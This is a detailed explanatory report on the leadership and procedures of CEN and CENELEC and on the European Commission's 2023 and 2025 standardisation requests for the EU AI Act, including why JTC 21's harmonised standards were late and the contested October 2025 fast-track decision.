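# The leadership of CEN and CENELEC and the standards requested for the EU AI Act

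## What CEN and CENELEC are, and who leads them

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) are private associations of national standards bodies. They share an office in Brussels and publish European Standards, which are voluntary technical documents on subjects such as toys, railways and software. EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which covers telecommunications, as the organisations that write standards to support EU legislation. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, according to their *Welcome to the world of European Standardization* (2026), an introduction for newly appointed committee officers.

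In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two associations to write standards for the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI, and they accepted. The Act became law in 2024. Its strictest technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk or in certain regulated products.

### Why the law leaves the detail to standards bodies

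The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, which the EU already uses for machinery, medical devices and many other products. Lawmakers set binding goals, and standards bodies write voluntary standards that describe how to meet them. For example, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks, and a standard on AI risk management can set out the steps. *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC training course for committee officers, attributes this division partly to pace, since the EU revises a law when policy requires it, whereas a standard should reflect the state of the art. Hilding and Fischer (2024), in *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, made the same distinction between political decisions and technical standards for AI.

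A harmonised standard is a European Standard that a recognised body adopts at the Commission's request to help apply EU law. It gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Danish Standards, the national body that runs the secretariat for the AI work, told EU governments in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) that organisations that follow harmonised standards "have the right to presume that their systems meet requirements" in the Act. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show another way that it complies.

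The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a harmonised standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex, called ZA in CEN and ZZ in CENELEC, with a table that matches its clauses to those requirements. CEN-CENELEC told the new officers that a standard need not cover every requirement, but the table must accurately show which ones it covers.

A standard can be cited only if the Commission has first issued a standardisation request, a formal decision asking for the standard by a set date. The associations cannot attach conditions to their acceptance, such as funding or a promise of later deadlines, and accepting commits them to deliver on time. When the request expires, so does the legal framework for offering standards to the Commission. Any amendment requires a new request, which the course materials describe as "not a quick exercise".

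### The normal course of a standard

The procedure described below comes from the January 2026 edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2*. Earlier editions applied when the associations accepted the AI request in 2023 and when they changed the procedure for that request in October 2025.

Drafting begins in a working group of experts, whom the national members appoint to serve in a personal capacity. Organisations with observer status may also send experts. The draft then goes to the parent technical committee, where national delegations sit. The committee's chair must judge whether there is consensus. If consensus proves impossible, a majority of the national members can decide, and the committee records any sustained opposition.

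The next stage is the Enquiry, in which the national members circulate the draft for public comment and cast a first vote on it. This takes 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for an extension beforehand. The committee must then decide what to do about each comment, which can be the slowest part of the process for a contested text. The revised text goes to a Formal Vote, which lasts eight weeks and cannot be extended. Members vote yes or no without conditions, and those voting no must give their reasons. After that, normally only obvious editorial errors can be corrected, though in exceptional cases the Technical Board may allow a limited technical correction to prevent a deficient standard.

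The two ballots alone therefore take 20 weeks. Under the ordinary rule, a committee may skip the second ballot, the Formal Vote, and go straight to publication only if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. Skipping the Formal Vote became central to the Technical Boards' attempt in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards.

To approve a text, CEN requires at least 55% of the votes cast to be in favour, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. For work under a Commission request, both associations count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a class called Blue-type Members. If the Blue-type Members approve a text, it is adopted even if it fails in the vote of all members. If it fails only among the Blue-type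 Members, the matter goes to the Technical Board, and if the Board reaches no consensus, the Blue-type Members take a final vote.

After a positive vote, the Management Centre, the associations' joint secretariat, issues the definitive text. National members must then adopt it as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

Consultants assess each draft harmonised standard against the law, a further check that ordinary standards do not go through. They do this before the members vote, so that the committee can still correct the text and its annex. The Commission takes the last step, citation, and also decides when a superseded standard stops giving a presumption of conformity.

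### What each office decides

Each association's highest authority is its General Assembly, where the national members vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024), each CEN member sends up to five representatives, one of whom casts its vote, and the Assembly meets twice a year to settle general policy, the accounts and the budget. Between meetings, an Administrative Board runs the association. CEN's board has a President, three Vice-Presidents and up to nine other members, and normally meets three times a year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Structure and governance*. A joint Presidential Committee handles business common to both associations and steps in when their Technical Boards cannot agree on the scope or programme of a joint technical committee.

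The presidents' influence comes largely from chairing meetings. The President chairs the General Assembly, according to CEN-CENELEC's *About CENELEC*, and either a President or a Vice-President chairs each Technical Board. The Director General is the senior employee. A biography from UNE, the Spanish standards body, lists the duties as advising the Boards, carrying out their decisions, leading the Management Centre and dealing with the EU institutions. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The Management Centre*, the Centre has about 95 staff and takes its tasks from the Assemblies, Administrative Boards and Technical Boards.

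The Technical Boards matter most for the AI standards. They control the programme of standards work and are responsible, under the CEN-CENELEC regulations, for "promoting its speedy execution". They decide on working procedures and planning. They also set up and disband technical committees, allocate their secretariats, appoint their chairs and rule on appeals.

Each Technical Board consists of its President, its Vice-Presidents or both, and one Permanent Delegate from each national member. Each member has one vote, and the Board decides ordinary questions by simple majority if it cannot reach unanimity. The Director General is not listed as a member, and the Management Centre provides the Board's secretariat. Commission officials and partner organisations may attend the general sessions as observers. These partners include the four EU-funded stakeholder organisations that represent small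 firms, consumers, the environment and workers. The members can also meet without observers.

Under the regulations, the Technical Boards decide on "approval or refusal" of a request from the Commission, by weighted vote and by correspondence. Yet in the same month, January 2026, CEN-CENELEC told its new officers that CEN and CENELEC formally accept or reject a request, and "not the BTs" (the Technical Boards). Probably the Boards decide, and the associations, as legal persons, then give the Commission its formal answer.

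The Boards can also delegate powers. CEN (2026) explained in a webinar that, since 4 February 2026, CEN's committees and the joint committees that CEN leads have taken three kinds of decision without consulting the Board: withdrawing a document, removing its link to legislation, and asking for a second Formal Vote on a harmonised standard.

### JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC announced their Joint Technical Committee 21 "Artificial Intelligence" (JTC 21) in March 2021, more than two years before the Commission's request. According to the European Commission, the committee grew out of a focus group on AI they had set up in December 2018. The founding announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also credited a German standardisation roadmap and CEN and CENELEC's response to the Commission's White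 Paper on AI. It gave the committee two main jobs. One was to identify and adopt suitable international standards, above all those of SC 42, the AI committee of the global bodies ISO and IEC. The other was to write new standards for European needs, including support for EU law.

The committee answers to both Technical Boards, which approve its work programme. Each country sends one common delegation on behalf of its CEN and CENELEC members. Only national members vote; the Commission, the stakeholder organisations and other partners are observers, according to a CEN-CENELEC course on CEN's committees (2026). Observers can still influence the text considerably. Danish Standards told the Council of the European Union in September 2025 that the Commission's AI Office took an active part in the working groups and continuously assessed whether the drafts met the request.

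JTC 21 is large for a technical committee. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said in July 2025 that more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries were taking part (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). Danish Standards told the Council that many of them were new to drafting standards. JTC 21 has set up a task group on inclusiveness to make it easier for all relevant stakeholders to take part.

Hallensleben chaired JTC 21 in February 2024, with Patrick Bezombes as vice-chair and Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards as secretary, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024). A joint committee's secretariat nominates its chair, and the Technical Boards appoint the nominee for an initial term of up to six years. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national viewpoint, but still has influence because the chair judges whether a draft has enough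 consensus to go forward. The secretary also has no vote and is responsible for keeping the committee to its timetable.

### The office-holders since 2023

Most of the dates below come from the biographies in CEN-CENELEC's *About CEN* and *About CENELEC* and from the associations' announcements of each leadership change.

| Office | Holder | In office |
|---|---|---|
| President of CEN | Stefano Calzolari | 2022 to March 2026 |
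| President of CEN | Ulrika Francke | from 20 March 2026 |
| President of CENELEC | Wolfgang Niedziella | to the end of 2024 |
| President of CENELEC | Riccardo Lama | 2025 to 2027 |
| CEN Vice-President Technical | Iuliana Chilea | from January 2026, for two years |
| CENELEC Vice-President Technical | Jos Remy | from January 2025, for two years |
| Director General | Elena Santiago Cid | 1 January 2010 to 2 October 2025 |
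| Acting Director General | Cinzia Missiroli | from 3 October 2025 |
| Chair of JTC 21 | Sebastian Hallensleben | by February 2024; still chair in July 2026 |

Both associations elect a president well in advance, and the successor spends some time alongside the incumbent. CENELEC's members elected Lama, an electrical engineer from the Italian utility Enel, in June 2023, a year and a half before the handover announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Riccardo Lama elected next CENELEC President* (2023). Francke was elected in June 2025, nine months before taking over from Calzolari. She had been president of ISO in 2023 and 2024 and is the first woman to lead CEN, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Ulrika Francke Elected First Woman President of CEN* (2026). Ruggero Lensi was CEN's technical vice-president from 2018 to 2021, and Chilea took up the post in January 2026. The published biographies do not show who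 held it in between, when CEN accepted the AI request and later changed the procedure.

Santiago Cid was Director General for more than 15 years, including when the associations accepted the request. She played a large part in creating the joint Management Centre in 2010, and she developed the associations' relations with the Commission, ISO, IEC, and standards bodies outside Europe. Calzolari and Lama thanked her for this in CEN-CENELEC's notice of her departure, *CEN and CENELEC announce new Acting Director General*. The notice gives no reason for her leaving.

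Missiroli took over on 3 October 2025, eleven days before the start of the joint meeting at which the Technical Boards changed the procedure for the AI standards. She was already familiar with that work. CEN-CENELEC's staff list, *The Management Centre*, names her as both Acting Director General and Director of Standardization. In the second post, she is responsible for delivering standards on time and serves as secretary to both Technical Boards. The list names no permanent Director General.

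### What they have said about AI standards

Hallensleben has said the most in public. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that harmonised standards give AI developers legal certainty, particularly for high-risk uses. At the same conference a year later, he described European work on AI standards as moving "from regulatory alignment towards market empowerment", in CEN-CENELEC's paraphrase (2026). He meant that the next phase would add measurable quality, test methods and standards for particular uses to the earlier focus on risk and compliance. The published account of the speech does not mention that the standards for the AI Act were already late by then.

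Francke has spoken about AI only in general terms. In *Shaping the Future of European Standardization* (2026), an interview with the German standards body DIN, she named AI and new legal requirements as difficulties for the standards system and said, "We need to reform, become more digitalized and work faster." She did not mention JTC 21 or the AI Act. When Lama was elected in 2023, he promised to use standards to support EU legislation, but his statement was about electrification.

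The record on AI standards contains only collective decisions and announcements, not individual ones by Calzolari, Niedziella, Santiago Cid or Missiroli. The most important of these, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), attributes the October 2025 measures to the two Technical Boards. It does not identify who chaired the meeting or how any member voted, so the decision cannot fairly be credited to, or blamed on, any one leader. In April 2026 the associations again wrote jointly, in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026), that JTC 21 was working to make AI "safe, transparent, and trustworthy". CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Annual Report 2025* says that the associations' own governance review, completed in 2025, confirmed a need for more "clarity, coherence,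 and accountability in decision-making", but it does not connect that finding with the AI standards.

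## The Commission's 2023 request and its 2025 replacement

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards twice. It adopted the first request, decision C(2023)3215 (which standards bodies call M/593), on 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. On 23 June 2025 it replaced that request with decision C(2025)3871 (M/613), which follows the final Act. Both decisions are in the Commission's public register of documents.

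### The request procedure

The procedure for requesting standards comes from Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, last consolidated in December 2024 (European Union, 2024). The Commission decides what the standards must cover and sets the deadline. Before adopting a request, it must consult the standards bodies, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and either the committee for the law in question or other experts. A committee of member-state representatives must also give its opinion. The Commission publishes each draft request in a notification register and, since July 2016, has allowed four weeks for feedback.

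The standards bodies have one month after receiving an adopted request to accept or refuse it. By then they know the text well, because the Technical Boards set up an ad hoc group for every draft request. The group includes Board members, partner organisations and other interested parties, such as ISO and IEC. According to CENELEC's (2025) report to the Commission on 2023, it comments on the draft and works towards a common view on whether to accept. Any bargaining therefore has to happen before the Commission adopts the request. CEN accepted 13 requests in 2025 and rejected none.

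Acceptance binds the bodies to the deadline and obliges them to keep the Commission informed of their work. Article 10 sets no fine for lateness, but the Commission has some financial leverage. EU grants for drafting standards are normally lump sums, payable only if the bodies adopt the standards on time and allow small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups to take part.

The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that falls short, or set a new date through a new request. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write its own technical rules, called common specifications, but it has been reluctant to do so. In April 2025, with the AI standards already late, a spokesperson mentioned only possible "alternative solutions" for companies, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission later told the Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry in September 2025, that it was not then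 planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment.

### From draft to acceptance

The Commission named AI standards as an urgent need in its work programme of February 2022. It published a draft request on 5 December 2022 and took comments until 3 January 2023. Because the AI Act was not yet law, it had no committee, so the Commission consulted member-state experts on its platform for ICT standardisation. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for delivering the standards. The decision adopted in May 2023 moved the deadline to 30 April 2025 and was to expire on 28 February 2026.

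CENELEC reported that it accepted M/593 within the month allowed, so by around the end of June 2023. For CEN, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/593* links the request to a Technical Board decision, CEN/BT C058/2023. This evidence suggests that the Technical Boards, rather than a President or the Director General, took on the work. Neither source gives the votes.

M/593 was among the last requests accepted under the earlier voting rules. Since 9 July 2023, EU law has allowed only representatives of the national standards bodies to decide whether to accept or refuse a request. To comply, the Boards began using the double vote count for requests, starting with M/595.

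### Why the Commission asked so early

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, more than a year after the Commission's request. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, said the request came "well in advance" of the Act. In the 2022 draft of the request, the Commission said it wanted to prepare technically for applying the law.

The dates support that reasoning. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk requirements were due to apply two years later. The Commission had taken five and a half months to adopt M/593 after publishing the draft. If it had waited for the final Act and then taken as long to adopt a request, JTC 21 would have had about 18 months to write a full set of standards in a new field.

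The experts risked working towards requirements that lawmakers could still change. The Commission acknowledged in the draft that it might have to amend the request once the Act was final. The law also limited what it could request before the Act was in force, so M/593 requested only "European standards" and "European standardisation deliverables" (other kinds of technical specification), not harmonised standards. Even if JTC 21 had finished on time, the Commission would therefore have had to change the request before the standards could give a presumption of conformity.

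Another difficulty was that the draft request and the proposed Act both linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two should relate, as Ho-Dac (2023) observed in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. The European Ombudsman later noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should be designed and used. Waiting for the final Act would not have removed this problem, since the 2025 request still calls for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights.

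### The ten subjects

The subjects have stayed the same since the 2022 draft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) matches them to the final Act as follows.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record-keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
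| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

CEN and CENELEC must cover technical documentation (Article 11) in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, rather than in a separate standard. For conformity assessment, they may deliver another type of document instead of a harmonised standard.

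One item on the list was human oversight. The 2022 draft required the standard to cover measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and measures that the provider identifies for the user to carry out. Together, these had to enable users to understand and monitor the system, interpret and assess its operation, and intervene. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a wanted person, the draft also prohibited anyone from acting on a match until at least two people had separately verified and confirmed it. A standard would have to turn this rule into requirements that an assessor can check, for example by specifying what the two people must see and how the system records their confirmation.

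By 2025 the two-person rule was in Article 14 of the Act, and the Commission reduced this part of the annex to a general instruction to cover every element of that article. A cross-reference to "specific requirements" on human oversight for particular uses remained, but the shortened passage no longer contains those requirements.

The Commission kept a separate explanation of accuracy, defining it as a system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed. It warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, welcomed the definition on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, giving the example of a cancer test that scores well on "accuracy" yet misses many cancers. The requirement also became stricter. The 2022 draft asked for standards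 that would allow providers to declare their accuracy levels, whereas the 2025 request asks for standards that require providers to choose suitable measures, declare the results and validate them reliably.

### Reporting and participation

M/593 required a joint progress report every six months. Under the 2022 draft, CEN and CENELEC also had to submit a work programme within four months, give the Commission access to their overall project plan and promptly report any major concern about the deadlines. In their September 2024 report, they told the Commission of significant delays. On 19 June 2025, four days before it adopted the new request, the Commission replied to a later report. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it stressed the timeline, the links between the standards and the need for inclusiveness, and acknowledged progress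 on inclusiveness.

The draft also required the work programme to set out how small firms and civil society would take part and how CEN and CENELEC would obtain expertise on fundamental rights, and it required the progress reports to give evidence of this. JTC 21 had already created an inclusiveness task group in January 2023, on the initiative of Small Business Standards (SBS) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and ETUC has chaired it since then. SBS leads the working group responsible for some of the central drafting, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

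The balance of participation remains in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, in a JTC 21 survey launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and a headcount does not measure influence over the text. Shrishak had raised a related concern in June 2023, that although the request gave the public interest "a prominent role", it was unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models might conflict with it.

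### What changed in 2025

The Commission announced in February 2024 that it intended to revise M/593. It published its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) on 14 January 2025 and adopted the final decision five months later. This time it also consulted the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives that the Act created.

| Point | M/593 (2023) | M/613 (2025) |
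|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To support EU policy on AI | To support the AI Act |
| Main documents requested | European standards | Harmonised standards |
| Subjects | Ten | The same ten |
| Delivery and final report | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every three months |
| Work programme | Within four months (2022 draft) | Detailed update within two months |
| Expiry | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

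The Commission also rewrote the detailed requirements in the second annex. For most subjects, the standards must now "comprehensively cover" every element of the relevant article. Where a standard defines a term differently from the Act, it must note the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. The final decision dropped the January draft's requirement that the standards include criteria for judging the competence of the people who carry out conformity assessments.

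The 2025 decision sets more detailed conditions for using international standards. In its earlier decision, the European Commission (2023) noted that CEN and CENELEC could adopt certain ISO and IEC standards as European ones. They may now do so only if the international standard is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. The Commission has judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

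The new delivery date was unrealistic. When the Commission adopted the decision, the old deadline had passed almost eight weeks earlier and the new one was less than ten weeks away. The updated work programme was not due until late August, and the first three-monthly report would have come after the deadline. The Commission had kept the date from its January draft, although CEN-CENELEC had said publicly in April that the work would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025).

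CEN nevertheless accepted within a month. Refusal would have been worse for the project, because under the decision the 2023 request would then have continued to apply. That request's deadline had already passed, and it did not cover harmonised standards. The final text of this fallback clause misidentifies the 2023 decision as C(2019) 4281, an apparent slip that was not in the January draft.

### Why CEN and CENELEC call it an amendment

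In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC referred to M/593 "and its Amendment M/613". CEN's annual report lists the new request as "M/593 Amdt 1", and iTeh Standards' *M/613* has a similar title. The label "amendment" probably dates from the drafting stage, because the January text was an amending decision that changed M/593 clause by clause. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the 2025 request was "an amended version".

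Legally, however, M/613 is a new decision. The Commission explained in the preamble that it repealed and replaced M/593 for clarity, because the changes were so extensive. The subjects and much of the work carried over, but the obligations now come from the 2025 decision, and every harmonised standard written under that decision must refer to it.

### Whether the date moved again

A presentation by Danish Standards to the Council of the European Union in September 2025 gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision. No known later decision explains the difference. CEN's list of requests accepted in 2025 has only one on AI, and none of the 16 ad hoc groups set up that year was for a further change to it. The presentation may have the wrong year, or it may give the date when the Act's high-risk requirements were then due to apply instead of the deadline.

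In October 2025, the Technical Boards set their own target of late 2026, which did not change the legal deadline. The later agreement to postpone the high-risk requirements, reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, did not change that deadline either, because the agreement concerns when companies must comply. The date in M/613 that still matters is its expiry on 28 February 2027, only two months after the Boards' target period ends. After that, CEN and CENELEC would need another request before they could offer the Commission the remaining standards.

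## Why the deadlines were missed, and how the Technical Boards changed the procedure

The first standard written for the Commission's AI request went to Enquiry in the autumn of 2025, about six months after CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the full set. They had warned of a delay two weeks before the April 2025 deadline. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) quoted their forecast that the work "will extend into 2026". They expected the first drafts during 2025, which would then need editing, a Commission assessment, consultations and votes.

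In September 2025, Danish Standards gave the Council of the European Union a more precise forecast, in which mature drafts would start going to public consultation in the last quarter of 2025 and the first standards would follow in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. A month later, the Technical Boards set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the main group of standards. That was too late for the AI Act's original timetable, under which the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026.

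### Too little time

The 2023 request allowed less than two years. In their February 2024 presentation for CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21's managers asked how they could build solid harmonised standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years". The average for European standards may be even longer. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to cut it from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

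The two ballots needed 20 weeks, so JTC 21 would have had to agree its drafts by early December 2024 to meet the April deadline, even if it spent no time dealing with comments between the ballots.

Danish Standards gave the Council other reasons for the delay, namely that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that building consensus took time in a large committee with many newcomers. These reasons are plausible, but CEN and CENELEC could have foreseen most of them. JTC 21 was already two years old when they accepted the request, and the Commission had moved the deadline by only three months between its draft and its decision.

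### Faults in the drafts

In February 2025, about ten weeks before the deadline, the Commission reviewed all the drafts. A dozen officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, applied the checklist that outside consultants normally use to assess harmonised standards. Under the checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. It should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

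Such faults take time to repair. If a draft only tells a provider to keep errors at an acceptable level, for example, an assessor has nothing to test until the drafters agree on a measure and a method. Overlaps between standards add to the work. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a draft on bias whose management requirements interact with those on risk and quality management, so a change to one text can force changes to the others.

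The structure of JTC 21's AI trustworthiness framework was still changing months after the review. In November 2025, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had approved new scopes for both parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since divided the first part into three, according to a list on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

The doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), which includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, explains the lack of detail by arguing that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet warns that the trustworthiness framework could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements, which is close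 to what the Commission tells drafters to avoid in its checklist. Gornet also blames the breadth of the Act, because it is hard to write precise requirements that suit many kinds of AI system, and recommends standards for particular uses instead.

Using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, might have saved some work, but the Commission ruled it out because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives.

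JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17. Writing it took time but cannot explain the wider delay, because prEN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach Enquiry.

The Commission's early checks also created work, although they probably prevented longer delays later. In late 2025, it reviewed the cybersecurity draft before Enquiry and identified improvements the draft needed to qualify as a harmonised standard. ETUC reported in December that the drafting team had since begun a comprehensive rewrite. Without the early check, the Commission might have refused to cite the standard after the team had finished it.

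### Too few people to write

At JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee had more than 1,000 experts, but many of them did little of the drafting. JTC 21's managers had already appealed in 2024 for "people who can write" and people who could build consensus. Davenport, who convenes the working group on engineering aspects, asked for more input on the governance and life cycle of datasets, and marked the section on measuring bias "help welcomed". ETUC was still asking for contributions on datasets in December 2025.

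Gornet found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and funding for drafting. The shortage of drafters could therefore affect whose views shaped the standards, as well as how quickly JTC 21 finished them.

The drafts were late for different reasons. In November 2025, the working group on datasets and bias was still at least a month away from issuing working drafts, so its main problem was probably a lack of authors. The risk management group had plenty of text, but also much disagreement over it. By December, it was completing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft. A small drafting group could help with the shortage of authors, but resolving the disagreements called for faster decisions, which were harder to achieve without weakening consensus.

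### The October 2025 decision

CEN and CENELEC tried milder measures first. By September 2025, they had shortened administrative processing times and put more resources into the work. They had also asked national standards bodies to support new experts and to send only high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus. The risk management group had set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks to finish the main standard sooner.

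On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The responsible working group had to finish dealing with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards before starting anything new.

The Boards went much further at their joint meeting of 14 to 16 October, less than two weeks after Santiago Cid left as Director General. They kept the Enquiry but changed what came before and after it.

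| Step | Ordinary procedure | October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group writes the draft | A small group of already active experts finishes six of the most delayed drafts, then sends them to the working groups for information and final comments |
| Enquiry | National members consult the public and vote | No change |
| Comments | The technical committee decides what to do about each comment | After a positive vote, comments wait for the next version |
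| Formal Vote | Members vote on the final text, unless the committee accepted no technical changes | JTC 21 can publish without this vote if the Enquiry vote was positive |

CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts when it announced the decision. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, identified their subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias. JTC 21 had at least four drafts on those subjects: the two parts of the trustworthiness framework, one on the quality and governance of datasets, and one on bias. The other two are uncertain because the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment and computer vision were also unfinished.

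Skipping the Formal Vote saves eight weeks. Postponing the comments could save more, especially for a text as contested as the one on risk management.

Ordinarily, a national member can vote yes at the Enquiry, send comments and check the revised text before the Formal Vote. Under the October measures, a member that votes yes can no longer count on any change to the first edition. To have a serious technical fault corrected before publication, it would have to vote no and hope that enough other members did too, because the shortcut applies only if the Enquiry result is positive.

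Companies would meanwhile rely on that first edition, which gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it, even if commenters have already found faults in it. CEN-CENELEC said that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication, but gave no date for finishing it.

### The project leaders' objections

A week after the meeting, leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that they objected to the Boards giving the most delayed drafts to "handpicked experts", which they considered contrary to the associations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. According to CMS, drafters also argued that the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

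Their case is strong. Harmonised standards are written by private bodies but have legal effects, and much of their legitimacy comes from letting people with different interests help write them and have their objections considered. Whoever chooses the members of a small drafting group has a large influence over the text. Limiting the choice to experts who are already active also favours those with time and money, who on Gornet's evidence are people from large companies. The working groups can still comment, but they no longer control the draft.

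The treatment of Enquiry comments makes this worse, because someone outside the small group could identify a real fault, explain it clearly and still see the standard published unchanged. Consumer groups and trade unions would suffer most, because they have no vote and depend on persuading others. Unless they persuaded enough national members to reject the whole draft, their comments would have to wait for the next version.

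It is less clear whether the Boards broke the rules. They have the power to decide on working procedures, and CMS described CEN-CENELEC as relying on existing rules. The Boards could argue that they followed the letter of the ordinary rule for skipping the Formal Vote, because a committee that postpones every comment has accepted no technical changes. That argument is based on the current regulations (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), which are later than those in force at the time. The project leaders' case is strongest on the handling of comments. The same regulations make the committee responsible for evaluating the comments and deciding what to do about each one, and the Boards took much of that choice away from JTC 21 by deciding in advance that comments would wait.

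### The Boards' defence

CEN and CENELEC responded on the same day. They called the departure from the usual process "exceptional" and said they wanted to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their own announcement, they also described the measure as temporary. They said that the small group would consist of experts already active in JTC 21, that the working groups would see every draft before Enquiry, and that the Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said they had taken the decision "in consultation with institutional partners" and the four EU-funded stakeholder organisations.

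The argument for speed has some merit. Without harmonised standards, each company has to work out for itself how to meet the Act's requirements, which is hardest for small firms. Some drafts also needed writers more than another round of discussion. An imperfect first edition could be more useful than none, provided JTC 21 revised it quickly.

The open Enquiry is a weaker defence, because the project leaders complained about the effect of comments, not the right to send them. The consultation also settles little, because CEN-CENELEC neither said that the four organisations had agreed to the measures nor reported their views. The newsletter for which ETUC provides the secretariat reported in November that some JTC 21 experts had concerns, but it took no position. The consumer organisation ANEC had experts in all the working groups, according to the European Commission, so it stood to lose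 influence if drafting moved elsewhere. The environmental organisation ECOS had less influence to lose because it mainly monitored the work.

### What followed

The Commission had already urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays. ETUC reported that, at the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission's representatives supported the Boards' recent decisions. They also said that the Commission would assess every requested standard before its Enquiry. This timing mattered more because the Enquiry draft might now be the final text. If officials found a serious fault later, they would have to refuse to cite the standard or wait for a new version.

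In the same week, however, the Commission weakened the case for haste. On 19 November 2025, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules until harmonised standards and other support were available. The rules would still have applied by December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products, even if the standards were not ready.

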